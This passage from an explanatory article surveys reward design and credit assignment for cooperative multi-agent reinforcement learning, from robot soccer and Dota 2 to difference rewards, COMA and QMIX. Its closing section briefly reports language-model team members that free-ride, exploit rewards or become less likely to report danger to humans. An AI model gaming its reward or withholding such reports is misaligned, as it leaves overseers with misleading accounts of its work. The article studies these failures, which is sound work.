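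The comparison also does not test whether role rewards help. Kim and colleagues measured every method during training by the total reward, which includes the role rewards, and they appear to have trained the other three teams on that total as well. If so, all four teams had role rewards, and the two-stage team differed in learning from them separately before learning from the total. Kim and colleagues could have tested the effect of role rewards by training a team with the same method but without them. They argue that rewards for goals or wins alone are not enough for robots to learn robust play, which agrees with the first result from Electronic Arts. However, a shaping reward for the whole team might also have supplied the missing feedback.

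### Changing roles during play

Unity's first goalkeepers and Kim and colleagues' robots kept the same role for the whole match. Fixed roles are simple, but they cause problems when the goalkeeper is stranded upfield. The nearest defender should then cover the goal, but its own reward may provide little incentive to do so.

The designer can instead reassign the roles during play, for example by making the player closest to its own goal the keeper. Each player's observation then has to include its current role.

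A rule like this also lets players influence which reward they receive. Suppose the keeper loses 1 for a conceded goal and the striker loses 0.1. When a goal is almost certain, a keeper that runs upfield past its teammate becomes the striker and loses only 0.1. The players would learn to hand over the keeper role when the team most needs a keeper. Assigning the roles when the opponents win the ball, and keeping them fixed until the attack is over, prevents this.

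Position bonuses can also reward a player for running back and forth as it changes roles. Suppose the keeper's potential is 0.1 at its own goal and 0 upfield, while the striker's is 0 at its own goal and 0.1 upfield. A keeper earns 0.1 by running back to its goal. If it then becomes the striker, it earns another 0.1 by running upfield, and after changing back to keeper it can start again. It collects 0.2 per round trip without touching the ball. To prevent this, the designer has to count the change in potential when a player changes roles. A player that becomes the striker at its own goal then loses 0.1 at that moment, because its potential drops from 0.1 to 0.

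A gentler approach is to suggest roles without enforcing them. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, tested this in a soccer exercise where players called keepers try to keep possession of the ball in a small area while takers try to win it. Only the takers were learning, and each repeatedly chose between tackling for the ball and marking a keeper.

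Devlin and colleagues gave one taker a potential-based bonus for tackling and the others one for marking. The potential depended on both the player's situation and its action. Because such bonuses cancel out over an episode, the tackler could still learn to mark when marking worked better. They also tested a bonus for spreading out, both alone and combined with the role bonuses.

They repeated each experiment at least 25 times. In games of three keepers against two takers and four against three, teams with bonuses settled on their policies sooner than teams without them. In the four-against-three game, teams with bonuses also ended up winning the ball faster. In theory, potential-based bonuses don't change which combinations of policies leave no player able to gain by changing only its own policy. But they can affect which of those combinations a team reaches, because they affect what the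 players try first. Devlin and colleagues therefore warn that a misleading bonus can leave a team with a worse final policy than it would have found without the bonus.

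## Mixing individual and team reward

A player can also receive a weighted average of an individual reward and the team reward:

reward = (1 − w) × individual reward + w × team reward

The mixing weight w ranges from 0 to 1. At w = 0 the player learns only from its individual reward, and at w = 1 only from the team reward. The mixture gives each player a single number to learn from, whereas Kim and colleagues trained their robots on role rewards and on a combined total in turn.

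Take the goalkeeper that wrongly receives a striker's reward of 1 for a goal and −0.1 for a concession. Advancing raises its team's chance of scoring by 0.08 and its chance of conceding by 0.15. The two rewards therefore change by:

individual reward: 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.065

team reward: 0.08 − 0.15 = −0.07

The change in the mixed reward is

(1 − w) × 0.065 − w × 0.07 = 0.065 − 0.135w

When w is above 0.065/0.135, or about 0.48, this is negative and the keeper earns more by staying. In practice, w needs to be well above that threshold, because a small difference takes many trials to detect. At w = 0.5, staying is better by only 0.0025 per play, and by the earlier formula the keeper would need about 350,000 trials of each choice to detect the difference reliably. At w = 0.8, it would need about 1,500.

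More generally, if a choice adds g to a player's individual reward and takes l from the team result, the player avoids it when w is above g/(g + l). Multiplying the striker's individual reward by ten would make g 0.65 and raise this threshold to 0.90. A published mixing weight therefore means little unless the sizes of the two rewards are also reported.

### Why a mixture can beat either reward

Now suppose the keeper has a more suitable individual reward of −1 for a concession and 0 for a goal. With a mixing weight of w, the keeper gains w for a goal and loses 1 for a concession. The table applies the earlier formula to two of the worked cases. In ordinary play the keeper should stay, and in the other case the team needs it to join the attack.

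| Mixing weight | Trials of each choice to learn to stay in ordinary play | Trials of each choice to learn to advance when the team needs an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Never, because staying earns more |
| 0.5 | 150 | 1,950 |
| 1 | 670 | 200 |

The keeper learns to join the attack only if w is above one third. With a weight of 0.5, it learns ordinary play more than four times as fast as with the team reward alone, but it learns to join the attack about ten times more slowly. This favors starting with a low weight and raising it later, though a fixed weight is easier to manage and may be good enough.

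### Comparing fixed weights

The simplest way to choose w is to train teams with several fixed values and compare them by team result, because the mixed reward changes with w.

*Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) compared team, individual and mixed rewards for simulated routers. The routers had to split internet traffic among several paths to minimize the share of capacity in use on the network's busiest link. The team reward was 1 minus that share. The individual rewards used the same formula but counted only the links attached to the router, or all the links over which it could send traffic.

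The fixed mixture added the individual reward to the team reward at full size, which is equivalent to w = 0.5. Another version gradually reduced the individual reward during training, so w rose toward 1. The table shows the percentage of ten runs that converged on each of three networks.

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team only | 30% | 30% | 10% |
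| Individual, attached links | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Individual, reachable links | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Fixed mixture, attached links | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed mixture, reachable links | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Rising w, attached links | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Rising w, reachable links | 90% | 90% | 50% |

With only ten runs per entry, chance could explain a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 30% and 90%. Mixing did less to reduce the load on the busiest link. On the moderate network, the average load was lowest with an individual reward alone, at 62% of capacity. It was 64% and 68% with the fixed mixtures, and 73% with the team reward.

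Mao and colleagues recommend the fixed mixture, although the rising weight had the best convergence rates overall. Results with the rising weight were sensitive to how fast it rose and to the size of the replay buffer, which stores the past experience the routers learned from. The buffer held rewards calculated with older weights, so the same action in the same situation could appear with different rewards. A designer can avoid this by storing the individual and team rewards separately and mixing them only when the algorithm uses them. Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary.

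### When some self-interest beats full sharing

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, studied agents that belong to small groups within a larger population. They call an agent's set of weights its "credo":

reward = ψ × own reward + φ × group's average reward + ω × everyone's average reward

The three weights add up to 1. In one test, six agents in three pairs played Cleanup, a game in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Apples grow only if agents keep a nearby river clean. Like guarding a goal, cleaning is supporting work that earns no individual reward.

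Radke and colleagues ran each of 21 combinations of weights eight times and compared the average reward per agent. The weights only redistribute the reward for apples, so this average can rise only if the agents pick more apples. The table shows four of the combinations.

| Own reward (ψ) | Pair's average (φ) | Everyone's average (ω) | Average reward per agent | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
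| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | Four cleaners, two pickers |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than two full-time cleaners |

Agents that received only their own reward did worst. The best combination, with a weight of 0.2 on an agent's own reward, earned 33% more than full sharing. Picking the best of 21 combinations probably exaggerates the gain, but the five best all beat full sharing by at least 30%.

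The descriptions of what each agent did come from one typical run for each combination. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), which builds on this work, instead describes three cleaners and three pickers under full sharing, which is still too many cleaners.

Under full sharing, the agents cleaned too much because of a difficulty in learning, not because of their incentives, since all six would have earned more with four pickers. With full sharing, an agent gets one sixth of a point for any apple, whoever picks it. If its own reward has a weight of 0.2 and the team's average reward has a weight of 0.8, it gets a third of a point for an apple it picks and 0.13 for one picked by another agent. Picking an apple then has a clearer effect on the agent's reward, and cleaners still benefit from every apple. Radke and colleagues also suspect that credit assignment becomes harder as more agents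 share a reward.

Too much self-interest brought back free-riding. When agents gave their own reward a weight of 0.4 and their pair's average reward a weight of 0.6, only one pair fully divided the work. In another pair, the agent that should have cleaned also went after apples and relied on a different pair's cleaner.

Self-interest did not help in a simpler test, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which 25 agents chose whether to give up some reward so that a partner would gain more. Agents that fully shared rewards learned to cooperate with everyone, which was the best possible outcome. As the weight on their own reward grew, agents learned to stop cooperating. The best action was the same for every agent, so they had no division of work to discover.

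### Raising the weight during training

OpenAI raised the mixing weight during training for OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Each agent controls one character, or hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the weight "team spirit" and write it as τ:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × average reward of the five heroes

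Winning the game or destroying an enemy tower earns all five heroes the same amount, so team spirit affects only individual rewards, such as the reward for collecting gold and the penalty of 1 for dying. The table shows how the formula divides one point of individual reward.

| Team spirit | Hero that earns the point | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
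| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose a hero can sacrifice itself so that a teammate gains more individual reward. If the only effects are a penalty of 1 for dying and the teammate's gain, the team benefits if the teammate gains more than 1. With a team spirit of 0.3, the hero benefits only if the teammate gains more than 0.76/0.06, or about 12.7. This threshold falls to 2.25 at a team spirit of 0.8 and to 1, the same as the team's, at a team spirit of 1.

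OpenAI started with a team spirit of 0.3 and raised it to 1. Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to end up playing for the whole team, but found that a lower value early in training made the policy updates less noisy, which gave heroes clearer feedback while they learned to fight individually.

Short training runs with different fixed values of team spirit support this reasoning for the early stages of training. A value of 0 worked best at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Agents trained with a value of 0.5 were the fastest to reach a skill rating of 150. For comparison, a hand-written program had a rating of 100, and OpenAI's later agents exceeded 250. Berner and colleagues expected a value of 1 to work best later in training, but these runs were too short to test that.

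OpenAI also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. On day 13, OpenAI began raising Rerun's team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8. It planned to raise it to 1 later, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's skill level before then, so sharing reward fully was not necessary to reach that level.

The timing of the increase may also affect what agents can learn. Rerun's skill fell when its heroes began to use Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that any player can then pick up. Berner and colleagues suggest that the original agent avoided this problem because they introduced the item only after the agent's team spirit had reached 1.

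### Letting match results choose the weights

An outer search can also adjust the weights according to which players win. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever et al., 2019) used this approach for simulated two-against-two soccer. The players had simple round bodies with two arms, and a match ended after 45 seconds or when a team scored.

Each player's reward had four parts, covering goals scored, goals conceded, its own speed toward the ball, and the ball's speed toward the opponents' goal. Speed toward the ball depended on the player's own movement, while both teammates shared the reward or penalty for a goal. The formula contains no single w, but the weights on the four parts do the same job. Each part also had its own discount factor:

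total = Σⱼ αⱼ × (discounted sum of reward part j, using γⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the weight of part j and γⱼ is its discount factor. A player could therefore value goals far in the future but value running to the ball only over the next few moments.

Liu and colleagues trained 32 players at once and drew four at random for each match. Match results determined each player's Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. From time to time, the search compared a player with another chosen at random. If the ratings gave it less than a 47% chance of beating the other, a gap of about 21 points, it was replaced in three steps:

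1. It copied the other player's network.
2. For each setting, including the reward weights and discount factors, it had a 50% chance of taking the other player's value.
3. Each setting then had a 10% chance of a small random change.

Because teammates changed from match to match, a player kept a high rating only if it helped many partners win. The weight on running to the ball fell quickly. The weight on conceding fell toward zero at first and rose again late in training, so the players learned to score before learning to defend. The discount factors for goals and for moving the ball forward increased, while the one for running to the ball came to favor immediate reward.

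Early in training, both teammates ran to the ball, but later they spread out. The total number of passes stayed about the same, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common. Liu and colleagues also placed a player with the ball behind two opponents and put a teammate to its left or right. After 5 billion training steps, the player tried to dribble past the opponents wherever its teammate was, but after 80 billion it tried to pass.

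These results show that players can learn to cooperate without being rewarded for passing or spacing. They do not show how much changing the weights helped, because the search also copied networks and tuned learning rates. Selecting by wins can also favor players that do well only against opponents in their own population. Players with separate discount factors learned faster and had the highest rating in a tournament among the trained teams, but against outside opponents they finished behind players with a single discount factor.

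The search takes a lot of compute because it trains a whole population for billions of steps. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* tries a smaller version of the idea, in which agents adjust their own credos during training. The experiment starts them at full sharing in Cleanup to see whether they can escape the poor division of work.

For most teams, it makes sense to try a few fixed weights first and add a schedule only if the players learn basic skills but still neglect the team result. More recent work on learned rewards does not change this advice. In *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration*, Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to give simulated football players an extra reward that encouraged them to keep possession. In another version, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations made training 18.8% more efficient.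 Both versions gave all players the same extra reward, so they do not test how much of a player's reward should be individual.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A mixture with w below 1 changes what a player gains from each choice. Added to the team reward, the potential-based bonus described earlier can give a player individual feedback without doing so:

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

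Over three steps, starting from a situation with potential Φ₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Setting Φ₃ to 0 at the end of the episode leaves only −Φ₀, which is why a single agent's best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus does not have this form, and the designer knows nothing else about the task, there is always some task in which the bonus would change the best policy.

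Discounting slightly changes the rewards in the earlier example, where having the ball has a potential of 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the reward is 0.099 for winning the ball, −0.001 for each step in possession and −0.1 for losing the ball. The small penalty at each step makes the discounted rewards sum to exactly zero.

An ordinary bonus for touching the ball cannot have this form. A player can touch the ball, let it roll and return to the same situation with an extra 0.2 of reward, whereas changes in the potential Φ around such a loop add up to zero, ignoring discounting.

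A bonus for each step in possession has the same problem. Baghi and colleagues give 0.0001 per step for possession and 0.05 for each completed pass, so 20 passes are worth as much as a goal even if the ball ends up where it started. *Diversity is Strength* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a possession reward made a football team more defensive when it was ahead. This was useful because the researchers wanted training opponents with varied styles of play.

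Liu and colleagues' experiment rewards a player for its speed toward the ball but doesn't penalize it for running away, so the player can collect the reward again by going back and forth. The experiment also rewards the ball's speed toward goal, and this reward becomes negative when the ball moves backwards. Ignoring discounting, the ball reward adds up to roughly the net distance the ball has gained, which is close to a potential-based bonus.

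OpenAI based its Dota 2 rewards loosely on potentials, but Berner and colleagues state that the guarantee does not apply to these rewards. A hero keeps the reward for collecting gold even if it later loses the gold. Heroes are rewarded for gaining health and penalized for losing it, but OpenAI multiplied both amounts by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. A hero that loses health worth 1 point ten minutes into the game therefore loses 0.6, and it gets back only 0.36 if it recovers that health ten minutes later.

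The guarantee is weaker with several learning agents. As described for the KeepAway takers, the bonuses don't change which combinations of policies are stable (the Nash equilibria), but they can affect which one the team reaches.

In the earlier example, two players earn 0.10 if one attacks and the other defends, and 0 if both defend. A potential-based bonus for standing near the goal may lead player 1 to try defending first, and player 2 then gains by attacking. But if player 1 has already learned to attack while player 2 defends, switching alone would lower its reward from 0.10 to 0, and the bonus does not make up for that loss.

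## Rewarding each player for its contribution

A designer can also reward each player for the difference it makes to the team result. The same formula then works for a goalkeeper, a defender and a striker, because it counts goals and ignores who made the save or the tackle. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. Researchers now usually call it the difference reward:

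difference reward = team result − team result without the player, or with a default action in its place

In the first worked case, the team result is 0.10 if the keeper stays on its line and 0.03 if it advances. Suppose it would be −0.40 with no keeper. The keeper's difference reward is the team result minus this −0.40, which gives 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 for staying and 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43 for advancing. Because the same −0.40 is subtracted from both results, the rewards differ by 0.07, just as the team results do. The keeper therefore ranks its choices as the team would. Wolpert and colleagues call such rewards "factored", meaning that when one player alone changes its action, its reward rises if and only if the team result rises.

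The formula also corrects the mistakes that Unity's role rewards caused in the worked cases. When the opponents counter-attack, the team result is −0.15 if the striker stays forward and −0.02 if it comes back. If the team result without a striker would be −0.25, the striker earns 0.10 for staying forward and 0.23 for coming back.

Like the team reward, the difference reward gives two players no reason to swap jobs if neither gains by switching alone.

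### Holding other events fixed

The team reward already ranks choices correctly, so the main reason to use a difference reward is to reduce noise. It does this only if the comparison holds constant the events that the player did not affect. Adding 0.40 to every reward, for example, would leave the variance unchanged.

The keeper that makes one decision in a match of ten plays needed about 4,900 matches for each choice when it learned from the final goal difference. A simulator could also play the match without the keeper in that one play, where the team's chances of scoring and conceding become 0.20 and 0.60. Goals from the other nine plays cancel when one match's result is subtracted from the other's, but only if the simulator repeats those plays exactly. If it draws new random events, lucky goals in the second match add noise.

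The simulator can also keep luck the same within the play itself. Suppose the keeper's presence then either improves the outcome by one goal or changes nothing. The difference is 1 in 50% of plays if the keeper stays and in 43% if it advances, and otherwise it is 0. The earlier formula gives these totals:

| What the keeper learns from | Matches needed for each choice |
|---|---|
| Final goal difference | 4,900 |
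| Difference from a match with new random events | 10,200 |
| Difference from the same match with other events fixed | 400 |

A real comparison would be less tidy, because removing the keeper from one play can change where the next one starts.

### Choosing and computing the alternative

Instead of removing the keeper, the designer could compare it with a keeper standing at midfield. If the team result is then −0.30, because the extra player helps a little, the rewards become 0.40 and 0.33, which are still 0.07 apart. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, show that any fixed default preserves the ranking, but the choice of default affects how easily an agent can learn. Under some approximations, the best comparison is with the average result over the agent's own possible actions.

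The default must not depend on what the player did earlier. Suppose the designer compares the keeper at each moment with one that stands still at the keeper's current position. A keeper already on its line earns nothing for staying there. A keeper that has wandered to midfield earns 0.40 for running back, because standing still would give the team −0.30 and returning gives it 0.10. Over a whole match, the keeper gains by leaving the goal exposed and then running back to cover it. The designer can remove this incentive by starting the actual keeper and the default keeper from the same earlier position.

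In some tasks the designer can calculate the alternative result from a record of what happened. Wolpert and colleagues' method sets the agent's part of the record to zero and recalculates the team result, leaving the other agents' actions unchanged. This would fail for a goalkeeper, because erasing it from the record of a save doesn't change the score, so the save would earn no reward. The designer needs a simulator or a model of the game to work out where the ball would have gone.

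A separate alternative simulation has to be run for each player, so eleven players need eleven extra simulations. Ayvaz and colleagues, who train cars to provoke collisions, simulate only the next step with one car removed, then use a neural network to estimate the reward the other cars would collect from then on.

In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (2016), Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues tested an approximation of difference rewards that needs less information, using simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest. Each rover learned to predict the team result for a default situation and action, using only its own situation, its own action and the actual team result. Teams of 10 rovers reached 88% of the performance they had with exact difference rewards and did 23% better than with the team reward. With 100 rovers, the figures were 79% and 49%.

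The approximation no longer guarantees the right ranking. Across a million random situations, the learned estimates matched the direction of change in the team result 94% of the time with 10 rovers and 78% with 100. The estimates also ignore what the other rovers did on each occasion, so they cannot cancel noise as an exact comparison can.

### A test with 168 agents and a crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues compared difference, team and individual rewards in a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors was worth y × exp(−y/6), which is highest at six visitors and close to zero when the bar is packed. The team result was the sum of the seven nights' values. The individual reward divided each night's value equally among its visitors.

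The table shows the team result in a typical example after 2,000 weeks, when all nights counted equally.

| Reward | Team result | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 13.05 | Six agents on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh |
| Team | 6.01 | In between |
| Individual | 3.25 | Spread evenly over the week |

The best arrangement overcrowds one night so that the other six stay pleasant. Under the individual reward, an agent on the crowded night gets almost nothing, and it would get 0.31 by joining a night with six visitors. Under the difference reward, the same move would give it −0.03, because a seventh visitor lowers the night's total value, so the agent stays where it is. The individual rewards add up to the team result, as they did under Balch's closest-player rule, but in both cases this did not prevent conflict.

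Averaged over 50 runs, the team reward eventually led to the best arrangement too, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. When only one night had any value, the team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. The task suited the difference reward because an agent could calculate it from the attendance on its own night. For most soccer events, it is harder to calculate what would have happened without them.

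### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

Difference rewards need not add up to the team result. Suppose a team achieves 0 with no players, 0.3 with only a striker, 0.2 with only a keeper, and 0.8 with both. Removing the striker lowers the result by 0.6 and removing the keeper lowers it by 0.5, so these are their difference rewards. They add up to 1.1, more than the team achieves, because each reward includes the whole benefit of having the two together.

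The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies groups, divides the total exactly. It adds the players one at a time, records how much each raises the result, and averages over every possible order:

striker = ½ × 0.3 + ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.45

keeper = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.35

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains that the Shapley value gives equal players equal credit, gives no credit to a player that makes no difference, and assigns shares that add up to the total. These properties are useful for explaining a result or splitting a bonus. But learning agents' rewards do not have to add up to any particular total, and the Shapley value can rank a player's choices wrongly.

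Suppose the keeper plays further upfield, which raises its value alone to 0.35 but lowers the pair's value to 0.7. Its Shapley share rises from 0.35 to ½ × 0.35 + ½ × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.375, although the team result falls by 0.1. This happens because the Shapley share gives half its weight to how the keeper would do without a striker, which never happens in a match. The keeper's difference reward correctly falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

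The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. Two players form four groups, counting the empty one, but eleven form 2,048 and can join the team in about 40 million orders. A difference reward needs only one alternative per player. A designer can reduce the computation by estimating the Shapley value from randomly drawn orders. One hundred random orders of eleven players need at most 1,100 evaluations, apart from the empty team. If a player's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 between orders, the standard error of its estimated share over 100 orders is 0.02, whatever the size of the team.

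The shares from each order still add up to the total, but two equally useful players may get different credit by chance. Evaluating each group may take many matches. Learning the groups' values with a neural network avoids those matches but introduces instability that *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "notorious".

### COMA's learned comparison

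COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, makes a similar comparison without extra simulations or a hand-picked default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, start from one team reward and train a critic, a network that predicts the team's return from the full situation and every player's action. The critic is necessary only during training. For each player, the method then takes these steps:

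1. It reads the critic's prediction for the actions that all the players actually took.
2. It keeps the teammates' actions fixed and reads the prediction for every action the player could have taken.
3. It averages those predictions, weighting each one by how likely the player was to choose that action. This average is the baseline.
4. It subtracts the baseline from the first prediction and makes the player's action more likely if the result is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

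If the keeper stays 80% of the time, its baseline is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.086. Staying therefore earns a credit of 0.014 and advancing earns −0.056, so the gap is again 0.07. The baseline does not change the average direction of learning, because it does not depend on which action the keeper took. Tumer and Wolpert recommended this same average-action comparison, but Amato points out that COMA gets it "from a learned critic rather than from a model of the environment".

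COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as input, so it needs only one output for each action of the player in question. A critic with an output for every combination of the players' actions would be far too large. The method assumes that training can use the full situation and that the critic's predictions are accurate. An error of 0.1 in one prediction would be larger than the keeper's gap.

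*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows how the methods differ. Each of two players either follows its usual policy or tries a new action. The team's expected return rises by 5 if only player 1 tries a new action, and falls by 5 if only player 2 does or if both do. The following credits come from applying the formulas to the case where both players try a new action.

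| Method | Credit for player 1 | Credit for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal for both | −5 | −5 |
| COMA | 0 | −10 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | −7.5 |

The shared signal discourages player 1 from a good action because player 2 made a mistake at the same time. COMA does not change player 1's policy, and the Shapley value encourages the good action. Ji and colleagues' method can produce the same 2.5 and −7.5. It is designed to give every group of players at least as much credit as their new actions would have earned if the others had played normally.

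### VDN and QMIX

VDN, which Sunehag and colleagues developed partly in response to lazy agents, never compares a player with an alternative. Each player's network predicts a value from that player's own observation and action. The method adds the values to get a prediction for the whole team:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Training adjusts all the networks to reduce the error in this sum, as Kim and colleagues' first stage did for the robots in each role. Each network can capture only the part of the result that its own player's observation and action help to predict. Over many plays, the keeper's network learns that staying goes with better results, while the striker's network learns how shots affect the result. In a match, each player chooses the action with the highest value in its own network.

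This works only if the best actions for each player, chosen separately, also form the best combination. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes this assumption as common to this family of methods. It can fail when players must divide up jobs. In the earlier example, the team earned 0.10 if one player attacked and the other defended, −0.05 if both attacked and 0 if both defended. If training tries all four combinations equally often, the average result is 0.025 when a given player attacks and 0.05 when it defends. Both players then prefer to defend, and the team earns 0. Once both mostly defend, attacking starts to look better to both, and they may switch together.

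QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network, which can combine the players' values in more complicated ways. The only restriction is that raising one player's value must never lower the team's. QMIX can therefore represent a team that scores only when the passer and the shooter both do well, which a sum cannot represent exactly. But like the sum, it cannot exactly represent the attack-and-defend example, because whether attacking is better than defending depends on what the partner does. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues against the restriction for teams of language models for similar reasons, and uses counterfactual credit instead.

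### MA-POCA and players that leave early

Ordinary credit methods have trouble with an agent that leaves before the team receives the reward it helped earn, such as the agent in Unity's Dungeon Escape that disappears when it slays the dragon. The usual solution is to keep the missing agent in the data with a placeholder observation until the episode ends. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) found that placeholders slowed learning even in a simple test, where a network had to average up to ten numbers and ignore the missing ones.

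MA-POCA (Multi-Agent Posthumous Credit Assignment) gives the critic only the agents that are still active, using attention, which lets a network process a varying number of inputs. Suppose the critic predicts a 20% chance of escape before the dragon dies and a 70% chance afterwards, when only the slayer's teammates remain. The slayer's last action gets credit for the increase, even though the slayer will not be there to receive the reward. For active agents, MA-POCA uses a baseline like COMA's. The method assumes that the agents share one reward and that the critic can observe all active agents during training.

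Unity also uses MA-POCA with small individual rewards. In the capture-the-flag version of the game in *ML-Agents plays DodgeBall* (Berges, 2021), the team gains 2 for winning and loses 1 for losing, and an agent gains 0.02 for hitting an opponent with a ball. After 80 million steps of self-play against older versions of themselves, agents without the flag sometimes guarded their own base, though they received no specific reward for doing so. Berges does not compare MA-POCA with other methods in this game, so self-play and the team reward may have been enough to produce this behavior.

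### A comparison in StarCraft

A fair comparison of credit methods has to keep the rest of the learning algorithm the same. Zhao and Xie (2025) did this in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by building all the methods below on PPO, the algorithm that some of the players at Electronic Arts used. They also tested their own method, MACA, which combines three baselines. One averages over the actions of the whole team, one over the player's own actions, and one over the actions of the player and the teammates most closely connected with it.

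The table averages their win rates over three StarCraft II battles of each size, with five training runs per battle.

| Credit method | Five units per side | Ten units per side |
|---|---|---|
| MACA | 72% | 71% |
| Same signal for every unit (MAPPO) | 50% | 44% |
| Mixing network, as in QMIX | 53% | 34% |
| Sum of values, as in VDN | 36% | 27% |
| COMA | 5% | 1% |

MACA was significantly better than every other method in all six battles. Surprisingly, a plain shared signal did much better than COMA and the VDN-style sum. Foerster and colleagues had found that COMA significantly outperformed other methods of its type in StarCraft, so its results seem to depend heavily on the task and training details. The QMIX and VDN versions were adapted to PPO, so the originals might rank differently.

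Zhao and Xie also tested MACA with parts removed in two of their battles. With only the baseline for the player's own actions, which is essentially COMA with a better critic, it won less than 1% of the time in both. With only the other two baselines, it won 78% and 62%, compared with 87% and 76% for the full method. The single-player baseline helped only when combined with the baselines for larger groups.

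Working out each agent's credit from the team reward may be unnecessary when a suitable individual reward exists. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) compared individual and team rewards in the item-gathering task. In the ordinary version, agents with individual rewards consistently did better than agents with the team reward, even when the latter used QMIX to assign credit. In a version that needed cooperation but gave the whole reward to one winner, the individual reward failed in two of three settings.

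### Untried actions and untested keepers

Better credit assignment doesn't make players try new actions. If untrained attackers never score, removing any one of them leaves the team result at 0, so every difference reward is also 0. The critic in COMA or MACA has the same problem, because it can only extrapolate the value of a pass that no player has attempted. Zhao and Xie leave the connection between credit and exploration to later work. Until a team sometimes succeeds, its designer still needs shaping rewards, easier starting positions or some other way to get useful actions into the data.

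Weak training opponents can make an empty goal look safe under a difference reward, just as they can under a team reward. Suppose they shoot so rarely that the team result is 0.20 with a keeper and 0.19 with an empty goal. The keeper's difference reward for staying is then only 0.01, so it would earn more by joining the attack if that added 0.08 goals.

Adding a few strong opponents may not be enough to correct the critic. If a shot at an empty goal occurs once in 1,000 plays, 10,000 plays provide only about ten examples. Ji and colleagues train two critics and use the lower prediction, which makes overestimating a rarely tried action less likely but adds no examples of shots. The designer can add some by starting some training plays with an opponent already through on goal.

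## Role rewards in teams of language models

Researchers now also train teams of language models by reinforcement learning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy gives a probability for each possible next token. The designer creates roles by giving each member a different prompt (a set of instructions). For example, one member may plan how to solve a mathematics problem while another does the calculations. A program then checks the final answer, and every member receives the same reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

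In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, the team attempts each problem several times. The method compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely, whichever model wrote it, so a planner that wrote a useless plan gets the same credit as the solver that succeeded without the plan's help.

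Two of the soccer failures have also been observed in teams of language models, where some members contribute almost nothing and others do a teammate's job. The closest parallel to an undefended goal is in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), where agents became less likely to report danger to humans. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, lists five ways of exploiting rewards. Crowding into one job, as Balch's four forwards did, is not among them, possibly because many of these teams work in a fixed order that gives each member its own turn.

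### An agent that hands in blank replies

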